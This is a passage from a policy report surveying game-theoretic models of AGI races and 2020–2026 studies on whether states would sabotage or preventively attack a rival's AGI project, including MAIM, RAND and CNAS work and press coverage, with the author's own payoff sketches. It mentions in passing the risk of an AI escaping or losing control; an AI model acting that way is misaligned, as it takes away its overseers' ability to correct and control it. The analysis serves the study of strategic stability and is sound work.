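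When the prize is large and close, two numbers largely decide the result: the speed of unsafe development, v, compared with a safe speed of 1, and the probability of disaster, p, for a player that is never safe. If the prize is worth 1 per round of a safe race, two safe players get 1/2 each. Two unsafe players finish sooner and get (1 − p)v/2 each, so both are better off being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one, which gives it (1 − p)v. Against an even mix of opponents, safety therefore earns more only if

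1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)(v + v/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, players drift into unsafe development even though they would all do better with safe development. Han and colleagues saw a need for regulation in this range, but thought that regulation below 33 percent could do harm by slowing useful work.

In these models, the worst a player can do to a careless rival is to become careless too. Models in which players learn by imitation also suit AGI poorly, because the players need many races to learn from, and a state that loses the race to AGI may not get another.

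A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), came much closer to including sabotage. It let safe players give up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe opponent. The penalty could stop the opponent or even destroy work it had already done. When the prize is large and the penalty slows both players by the same amount, enough to halt the unsafe one, punishment favours safety in the entire range where players would otherwise come to neglect it.

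Han and colleagues had in mind penalties such as reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. They mentioned that a competitor might also use cyberattacks to get ahead, but said they considered only safe players responding to unsafe ones. A laggard in their model therefore cannot act against a careful leader, however much it fears the leader's success, and a punished player cannot retaliate.

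### Countries that can only speed up or slow down

Race models that replaced teams with states still did not let them attack each other. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the states choose only between safety and performance. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a laggard may catch up as its knowledge grows, and each side decides when to build the technology and how safe a version to use.

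The clearest case is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It models a race between two countries, with the United States and China in mind. They choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c.

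A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.6. The table shows each country's expected payoff for these values when c is 1.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whether or not the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 5 when they could have had 6. If c rises to 2, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, and mutual caution becomes stable as long as each country trusts the other to be cautious. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. A country can then punish a rival for accelerating, but only by accelerating too.

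Abraham and colleagues included conflict between great powers among the dangers that make up c. But the countries incur c only when AGI arrives, and neither country chooses the conflict. A preventive attack would have to come earlier, and one side would have to start it. B is also always positive, so even the loser of the race benefits, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of permanent domination.

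Abraham and colleagues list eleven possible extensions, including incomplete information, unequal payoffs and additional players, but none is an attack. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening preventive sabotage. Abraham and colleagues also thanked Zachary Burdette, a co-author of the later framework on preventive attack, for his help.

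Three later papers also leave out attack. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), "preemption" means deploying AGI before a rival does, at a higher risk of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game with safe and unsafe moves, and those who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often. This is useful evidence that falling behind makes people take risks, but the players could not attack each other.

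Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finally made harm to a rival a central choice. This is also a RAND paper about the United States and China that begins with a prisoner's dilemma, but here the countries can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same, so mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible once Root includes the growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control.

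The two RAND papers reach such different policy conclusions largely because defection means rushing in one and sabotage in the other. Root's result still depends on the payoffs. If sabotage usually failed, or provoked retaliation that did more harm than the sabotage did good, it would no longer be the better choice.

### Reasons the modellers gave

The modellers explained their questions and simplifications but rarely said why their models didn't let players attack. Even reasons based on the modellers' own statements are therefore partly inferred.

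Most of the modellers were studying safety, as Armstrong and colleagues had in 2013. Han and colleagues wanted to know when developers would behave unsafely, and Naudé and Dimitri looked for policies to prevent an unfriendly AGI. A modeller with such a question naturally gives players a choice about safety and little else. This is probably the best explanation for why the early models left out attack. It is less convincing as a justification, because fear of an attack can itself make a leader less careful, and none of these models can show that effect.

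The players were also often teams or companies, which do not normally use military force against each other. Naudé and Dimitri said in a footnote that by an "AGI race" they meant a competition to invent AGI among firms, government laboratories and inventors, as opposed to a conventional arms race between opposing forces. This explains well why their own model left out attack, but it can't explain the same omission in the work of Abraham and colleagues, whose players are countries. Companies can also sabotage each other, as Han and colleagues recognised when they mentioned cyberattacks.

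Some authors explicitly aimed for simple models. Han and colleagues kept to three strategies "for the sake of simplicity", and Abraham and colleagues wanted a model with only a few parameters that policymakers could use to compare strategies. Adding a third move would have raised the number of outcomes in their basic game from four to nine, and they would have had to estimate whether an attack would work and what the victim would do next. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses in prose how attacks, or the threat of them, could keep a leader from rushing ahead, but its decision table also omits attack and gives each side only two options, racing or not racing. Simplicity is a good reason to leave attack out of a first model, but it doesn't explain why Abraham and colleagues also left it out of a list of eleven ways to make the model more complex.

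Habit may partly explain why later models left out attack, though this is an inference. Naudé and Dimitri started from the 2013 results, and Abraham and colleagues called the 2013 model foundational. People who extend a model usually change its assumptions one at a time, and they may not notice an option that the original never included.

### Reasons that can only be inferred

In one case that Armstrong and colleagues studied, every team knows exactly how capable the others are, yet the laggard still cannot attack. This makes it hard to explain the omission by an assumption that no state would see a rival about to win in time to stop it, although that assumption would fit a very fast takeoff or a small secret project, both of which people took seriously in 2013.

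The assumption that rivals would see little of each other's work has become harder to defend as AI projects have grown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that rivals can probably see much of each other's progress as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, though it warns that this could change. IAPS expects China to watch American AI development closely. Even if visibility were poor, an attack would be less reliable but still possible, since governments sometimes act on bad intelligence.

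The modellers may also have left out attack because nuclear deterrence seemed to rule out war between the states most likely to lead. Gubrud had argued along these lines in 1997, but the modellers did not use his argument, and Abraham and colleagues evidently thought war was possible, since they counted it as a harm. Deterrence would also be an odd reason to leave out attack, because a modeller who thinks retaliation makes attack irrational can include it with a very bad outcome for the attacker and show that nobody chooses it, and the argument is less convincing for covert sabotage.

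Authors may also have worried that discussing the danger would make it worse. Brian Tomasik considered this in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, written in 2013 and last updated in 2016. A friend had warned him that governments might start an AI arms race earlier if they heard more about the idea, leaving less time for safety work. Tomasik suggested that if open discussion proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation without explaining why. He also cited the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each release something harmful, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to release it.

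Tomasik felt that the subject was "not too risky" to discuss. He reasoned that powerful AI was already familiar from films, so silence would not hide the basic idea. Governments could not design inspections or limits for a technology they did not understand, and if they began decades early, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. He also found that people who study military arms races rarely worry about discussing them in public, though he admitted that those who do worry would be the least likely to say so.

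Tomasik was writing about arms races in general, and a warning about attack might be more harmful, since it could make a leader expect an attack and prepare to strike first. But there is little evidence that this worry kept attack out of the models. Bostrom published his paragraph on a laggard's attack a year after the 2013 model, and Tomasik wrote that a country leading in nanoweapons might have a reason to attack everyone else while still ahead. An author who stayed silent because of this worry would probably not have said so, which makes the explanation hard to test.

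### Adding an attack to the 2013 model

The following sketch is this report's own illustration. It adds one move to the 2013 model, and its numbers are invented.

A laggard can either wait or attack the leader's project. As in the original model, the laggard's own safe success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. If it waits, it expects s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level and e is enmity. An attack costs k and succeeds with probability q. Success reopens the race, which is then worth V to the laggard. Failure leaves the race as it was. The attack is therefore worth

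qV + (1 − q)s(1 − e) − k,

and it is better than waiting if

q[V − s(1 − e)] > k.

Suppose the leader's safety is 0.8 and enmity is 0.9. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the laggard. If a reopened race is worth 0.4 and an attack has an even chance of success, the laggard gains 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.08) = 0.16 by attacking, before subtracting its losses from the attack, k. It attacks if k is below 0.16.

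With these numbers, a laggard that knows everyone's capability could overtake the leader by being reckless, but only if it is less than 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 points behind. A laggard too far behind to win that way therefore has the most reason to attack. In the 2013 model, a leader at least 0.9 points ahead can take full safety precautions at this level of enmity, so the risk of disaster is zero. If attack is added as an option, the laggard still attacks that leader when k is below 0.15.

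The next table shows the highest cost at which an attack pays for other values of s and e, with V and q unchanged.

| Enmity | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | never pays | never pays |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At a moderate enmity of 0.5, raising the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.8 removes the laggard's motive to attack. At an enmity of 1, the same increase makes no difference, because the laggard considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. To seem less threatening to such a rival, the leader would have to change what the rival expects to happen after the leader wins.

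The effect of safety also depends on the assumption that V stays at 0.4. Bova and colleagues' expected-payoff formula implies that a race between two evenly matched sides is worth S(1 − e/2) to each, where S is the expected safety of the winner. If enmity (e) is 0.9 and V is 0.4, S is about 0.73. If the reopened race were as safe as the current one, the attack would be worthwhile whenever k was below q × s × e/2. More safety would then make attack more attractive, because the laggard would be attacking for a chance at a more valuable prize. But a successful attack might just as easily make both sides more hostile and careless. If S fell to 0.5, V would be about 0.28, and the highest k at which attack is worthwhile would drop from 0.16 to about 0.10.

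### Retaliation, bargaining and timing

The sketch includes retaliation in k rather than modeling it separately. Suppose instead that the only drawback of attacking is a probability r that the leader destroys the attacker, and that the attacker considers this as bad as a disaster. With the original numbers, an attack is worth 0.24 without the risk of retaliation and (1 − r) × 0.24 with it. This beats the 0.08 from waiting as long as r is below two thirds, so a government with these preferences would attack even if it had a 60 percent chance of being destroyed.

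That result comes almost entirely from setting enmity at 0.9, which makes life under the leader nearly as bad as annihilation, so the threat of nuclear retaliation does little to deter an attack. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.32 and an attack that meets no retaliation is worth 0.36, so the laggard attacks only if r is below about 11 percent. Anyone who predicts war from a model like this has to defend the estimate of enmity first.

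The sketch leaves out bargaining. If k is 0.10 in the original example, the laggard gains 0.06 by attacking. If the reopened race is also worth 0.4 to the leader, the attack cuts the leader's expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.6. Both would do better than under an attack if the leader could give the laggard a share of AGI's benefits worth between 0.06 and 0.20. The commitment problem could still prevent such a deal, because the leader would hand over the share only after winning. The laggard might also prefer to steal the leader's work, which the sketch does not allow either.

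In the sketch, the leader does nothing while the laggard decides whether to attack. A real leader could hide or defend its project, attack first, or speed up. If it cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.5 to finish sooner, the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 50 percent, and in the table the laggard would have slightly more reason to attack.

The laggard also knows how safe the leader's project is and decides at one fixed moment. In practice it would have to guess how close the leader was and whether waiting another month would be too late. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that rivals would find it very hard to recognise the critical moment and would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

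## 2020 to 2026: how the early assumptions fared once attack was studied directly

From late 2024, several researchers made attacks on AGI projects a main subject, which they had not been in the race models. Their work makes it possible to check what earlier writers had mostly assumed about who would attack, whether the attacker could find and damage its target, and whether a government would take the risk. In 2026 a Washington think tank also took up the question, and news outlets in several countries reported on it.

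### Who would attack

In most of the early scenarios, the attacker was a leader protecting its position or one of two equal rivals. Bostrom gave only one paragraph in 2014 to an attack by the side that was behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made such an attack central to a scheme for keeping the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, at the time.

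Hendrycks and his co-authors call the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and has them at its mercy if it keeps control. The other states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Every state can foresee this, so none should make a bid for dominance. They think this already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and that it requires no treaty as long as everyone recognises the situation.

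*Superintelligence Strategy* ranked the possible responses by severity, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical attack on data centres and wider war. It argued that physical attack would probably be unnecessary. To keep a clash from spreading, it recommended that states make this ladder clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. It also proposed that states agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. It described the standoff as unlikely to last for decades, and expressed the hope that states would use it to develop ways of verifying an agreement.

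Bostrom had presented the laggard's attack as a danger of the race. In MAIM, the threat of that attack is meant to stop anyone from winning the race, ideally without anyone carrying it out. The weak point is the trigger, because a state can expect sabotage if any one rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, which leaves the decision to the most alarmed rival. If three rivals each have an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse that Tomasik worried about, applied to sabotage instead of publication.

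The historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give do not fit the scheme very well, because in none of them did a laggard stop a leader. They write that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, which goes further than the ultimatums Perkins found. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and they compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment. China and Iran were both trying to get a technology that other states already had. The examples do show that governments consider prevention and sometimes go ahead with it.

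Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, calls the idea useful in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* but doubts that the threat is credible. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent a definite act, the launch of nuclear weapons, but AI research advances by small steps, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which a rival should attack. He also finds it hard to imagine intelligence about the other side's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war. If the leading state shares these doubts, it will probably carry on, and the lagging state must then either start the war or show that it was bluffing. Russell had accepted that a threat carries this risk, but outsiders could at least detect the Soviet Union's first bomb test.

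Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, used the laggard's motive as an argument against racing. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argued that if both assumptions hold, a nuclear-armed rival has to expect its deterrent to stop working, so it has good reason to attack the American project while it still can.

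They found three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not realise what superintelligence would do. This contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- It keeps the project secret. They thought this was probably impossible at the scale required.
- Its rivals believe that they can still win. In that case the race is close, and the state may lose it.

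Katzke and Futerman argued that a rival might attack even though attacking a nuclear power could be as disastrous as losing the race, because it might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war. If it could use cyber or conventional weapons to remove the American lead, it might prefer some risk of nuclear war to permanent insecurity. They added that having these options could make an attack more likely, because full retaliation would seem less likely.

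They also listed loss of control over the AI and the concentration of power inside the winning country as dangers of racing. Given all three dangers, they described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to race. In the prisoner's dilemma that RAND later modelled, each state races whatever the others do. Reliable inspection may therefore be enough to stop the race in a trust dilemma.

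All of this depends on assumptions that Katzke and Futerman took from their opponents and did not defend. If Fearon is right that even very advanced AI would not defeat a nuclear deterrent, the laggard has much less reason to attack, and one argument for racing fails too. But a government may also race for economic growth or prestige without expecting to dominate anyone, and their argument applies little to that case.

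Turchin and Denkenberger thought in 2018 that a foreign government might attack a private company's AI project as if it belonged to the state, and this claim has since gained some support. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) quote research on how Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Those writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

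### Whether rivals can see and reach a project

Shulman and Armstrong thought in 2011 that AI research needed only skilled people and computers, and Bostrom thought in 2014 that a personal computer was enough. Developers of the most capable systems now depend on large data centres of specialised chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that satellites could easily observe a government superintelligence project. In terms of detection, the present is closer to the speech in which Miller's president has located the Chinese project than to those in which he cannot find it.

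A government could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that construction would then take three to five times as long and total spending would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be harder still. The longer construction period would also give a rival more time to interfere, so building a fortified site might provoke an attack.

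Iranian strikes reportedly hit Amazon data centres in March 2026, which is some evidence that commercial data centres are vulnerable to ordinary military force in wartime. The targets were not an AGI project, so the strikes are not evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI research.

Finding a data centre is also much easier than knowing what its owner uses it for, since the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or train a new system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead. The 2011 problem of verification therefore remains in a changed form,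 because inspectors and spies have a place to look but still have to interpret what they find.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington research group, doubts that American companies' security could stop China from following their technical progress. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might watch an American project closely and still not recognise its importance. China might also put more effort into designs that need fewer chips, which would be harder for American satellites to spot.

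Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The attacker would not have to destroy them all, however, because a surviving data centre could only continue the research slowly, whereas a surviving nuclear missile could still destroy a city. If progress is proportional to computing power and the leader is six months from success, destroying half of its computing power would extend the remaining work to twelve months, and destroying 90 percent would extend it to five years.

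But the leader can move its work to the computers that survive. If the AGI project uses only a fifth of the country's computing power and the attack destroys half of the total, the remaining half is more than enough. The project loses only the time needed to move, so the attacker has started a war to gain perhaps a few weeks. The calculation also holds only if computing power is the project's sole constraint. If the leader mainly lacks a new idea, destroying its chips matters less, at least until it has the idea.

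An attack on data centres would also have to come early, because once the leader has a working system, it can copy it to other sites, including ones the attacker does not know about. Early writers generally agreed that a laggard has a deadline, and modern data centres do not remove it. They do make activity before the deadline easier to observe and the target easier to hit, which makes both a treaty and an attack more feasible.

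### Whether leaders would attack

Burdette and Demelash give the most systematic account of how a state might decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project in their 2025 RAND framework, later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Earlier writers mostly described only a motive for attack, but Burdette and Demelash identified four variables that together shape the decision. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them at some length in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

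They begin with the shift in power that a government expects. They think the risk of attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. If AGI spreads slowly through industry and the armed forces, as most technologies have, states that are behind can hope to catch up. Shulman and Armstrong's scenario of ten years of progress in six months is close to the worst case for this factor. Fearon expects research to be turned into weapons slowly and unevenly, which would be much less dangerous.

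A government must also consider how effective an attack would be. To discourage attacks, Burdette and Demelash recommend that, if AGI depends on enormous amounts of computing power, its owners spread that power over many hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no small set of sites is essential. In the example of the project that uses a fifth of a country's computers, the attack fails because of the spare capacity.

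Some methods of attack are much more dangerous to the attacker than others. Covert sabotage might do the attacker little harm, while a strike on a nuclear power could lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities. A government therefore has to weigh each method's risks against its effects, and the safest methods may also be the least effective. A cyberattack that delays the leader by a month is of little use to a state two years behind.

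Finally, attack becomes more attractive if leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. For Burdette and Demelash, this includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands later, even if it never goes to war.

Burdette and Demelash applied the variables to three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. Leaders would have to believe both that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they could prevent this by force without setting off a general war that led to the same result. The second is hard to believe between nuclear powers, because a government frightened enough to attack is likely to face an opponent that can retaliate.

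Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This goes against MAIM, and against the emphasis that Duettmann and colleagues, and Turchin and Denkenberger, placed on the laggard. A plausible explanation is that a state that already has AGI knows what it can do, may have better weapons because of it, and faces a rival project that is still weak. A laggard has to guess what AGI can do and what weapons it has given the leader, and then attack a stronger opponent. In 1946, Groves reasoned much as Burdette and Demelash's monopolist would. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking, which is the closest historical test of the claim.

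Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and a 2025 article by Burdette and three co-authors at the low extreme. Much of the gap comes from different views of what political leaders will believe. Clark concludes that the danger depends on whether leaders become convinced that AGI will transform the world, and he thinks this creates a dilemma for government advisers. Explaining how powerful AGI could be may make leaders more willing to attack, but he does not think withholding that information is a good answer either. Tomasik's friend had a similar fear about arms races more than ten years earlier.

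*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers some evidence that beliefs matter in this way. It reports on a series of RAND games in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. An aggressive response is not necessarily an attack, and players do not have to live with the consequences of their advice. Still, the results suggest that the definition of AGI could affect how much force a government considers.

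Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. They observe that such complacency could reduce the risk of war but leave governments unprepared for an AI that escapes control.

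Rendall and colleagues do not regard these reasons as conclusive. The United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn violent, even if neither government had planned to attack a data centre.

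The comparison with Cuba supports the point that leaders sometimes accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a change they consider intolerable. But American aircraft had photographed the missiles, and the two governments had nearly two weeks to reach a bargain. An intelligence explosion might provide neither clear evidence nor that much time. Leaders might then fail to attack because they didn't know they had a reason to, or they might attack in haste on a mistaken report.

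### The idea reaches Washington

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a study by Jacob Stokes, who had been a national security official under President Obama. Press coverage made it the best-known discussion of attacking an AGI project, but the study's own advice should be distinguished from the headlines.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how this would change competition between the United States and China. It divides that competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one alone has it, or both have it. It adds that these phases might blur together if nobody can observe a definite moment when AGI arrives. A government that planned to act in the second phase would then have trouble knowing that the phase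 had begun.

CNAS's executive summary lists nine recommendations, none of which mentions bombing. One is to run an exercise on when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. CNAS also recommends talks with China about AI and better ways of tracking progress towards AGI.

Press accounts quote more of the study on the use of force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on a "laggard state" that might try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French technology site's article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one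 most likely to lead to war. According to a Chinese news report, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), he wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to begin assessing what intelligence they would need for strikes on the data centres where China trains and runs AGI. He called such strikes preventive and compared the task to how Cold War policymakers came to understand nuclear weapons.

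In these accounts, Stokes wanted the government to study an option he considered extremely dangerous. The headlines were simpler. Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) turned the option into an instruction. Wilkins wrote that the study assumes AGI is inevitable, although CNAS expressly declines to judge whether AGI will emerge. 中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on a Chinese military news page, has the words "extremely reckless" in its headline. In 看看新闻's headline, an AI expert says the talk of strikes shows American anxiety. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the proposal as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm. The entry's text is AI-generated from news articles, so it is evidence of the coverage and not of what Stokes recommended.

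A government can study an attack without having decided on one. The Joint Chiefs approved plans for atomic war in 1947 under a government that rejected preventive war. But Chinese officials who read the coverage cannot be sure whether it describes a study or a decision, and Duettmann and colleagues had warned in 2018 that suspicion alone could create a motive to attack. Public discussion of the intelligence needed for strikes also gives China a reason to hide or protect its data centres, which would make their purpose harder to judge.

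Turchin and Denkenberger expected Russia or China to be behind and to consider an attack. In the CNAS study, Stokes instead considers an America that has fallen behind, and gives two reasons to doubt that falling behind would justify a war. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI researchers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Stokes also argues that the first state to build AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence at an acceptable cost.

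### Resilience, restraint and talks

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND proposed that the United States prepare to survive a rival's progress instead of stopping it. The country would mainly make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. Gubrud had made a similar suggestion in 1997 for nuclear-armed states that fell behind, writing that they could build and hide more warheads instead of attacking.

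This strategy conflicts most directly with MAIM over resilience. Frelinger and Mueller, like Burdette and Demelash, want to make AI infrastructure harder to disable so that a rival gains less by attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to stay vulnerable so that no state dares to seek a monopoly. Both can be right about different situations. Spare data centres reduce the temptation to attack a country that is not trying to dominate anyone. But if rivals believe the country is seeking dominance, they may see the spare data centres as protection for that attempt and want to attack before the data centres are ready. The second half of the Rideout strategy avoids this problem better, since a state that can counter the leader's new weapons has less to fear from waiting.

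Patell and Guest asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They modelled several ways to solve this commitment problem.

Suppose that a leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and that a leader with aggressive aims would gain 50 by exploiting its AI. The leader could try to prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice in advance. This would be convincing only if an aggressive leader would refuse to do the same. But an aggressive leader would give up as much as 70, because it would both avoid the war and get to exploit its AI later. A restrained leader would only avoid the war, so it would give up at most 20. Sacrificing in advance therefore can't prove good intentions, because any sacrifice large enough to deter an aggressive leader is more than a restrained leader would accept.

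A promise works better if breaking it is expensive. In the model it binds even an aggressive leader once the cost of breaking it is at least as large as the gain from exploitation. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could be that costly if the gain is control over its rivals. Governments also change. Let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive after it gets its advantage, c the cost of war to the rival, and V the rival's loss if the leader then exploits it. The rival holds back only if

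pV ≤ c, or p ≤ c/V.

Suppose the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from subjection. It attacks once p, the probability of subjection if it doesn't attack, exceeds 20 percent. If the leader's nuclear weapons raise the loss from war to 80, that threshold rises to 80 percent.

These results assume that the rival is certain the United States will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think that real governments would be much less sure, which makes reassurance easier. If a rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it, the combined chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. This is below the 20 percent limit, so the rival waits. If it becomes certain of the first two, the combined chance rises to 50 percent and it attacks. Reassurance that is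 enough today may therefore fail as the technology improves.

Patell and Guest suggest starting with diplomacy, rules for how the government uses AI internally, limits on the president's war powers, and AI systems instructed to respect other countries' sovereignty. Their more speculative ideas include an "active shield," a term Drexler used in 1986.

CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. It thinks the prospects for diplomacy have improved since then, and it wants the possible arrival of AGI on the agenda. Such a channel might also help with false alarms. If a large data centre failed, its owner could ask the other government about it before assuming sabotage, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.
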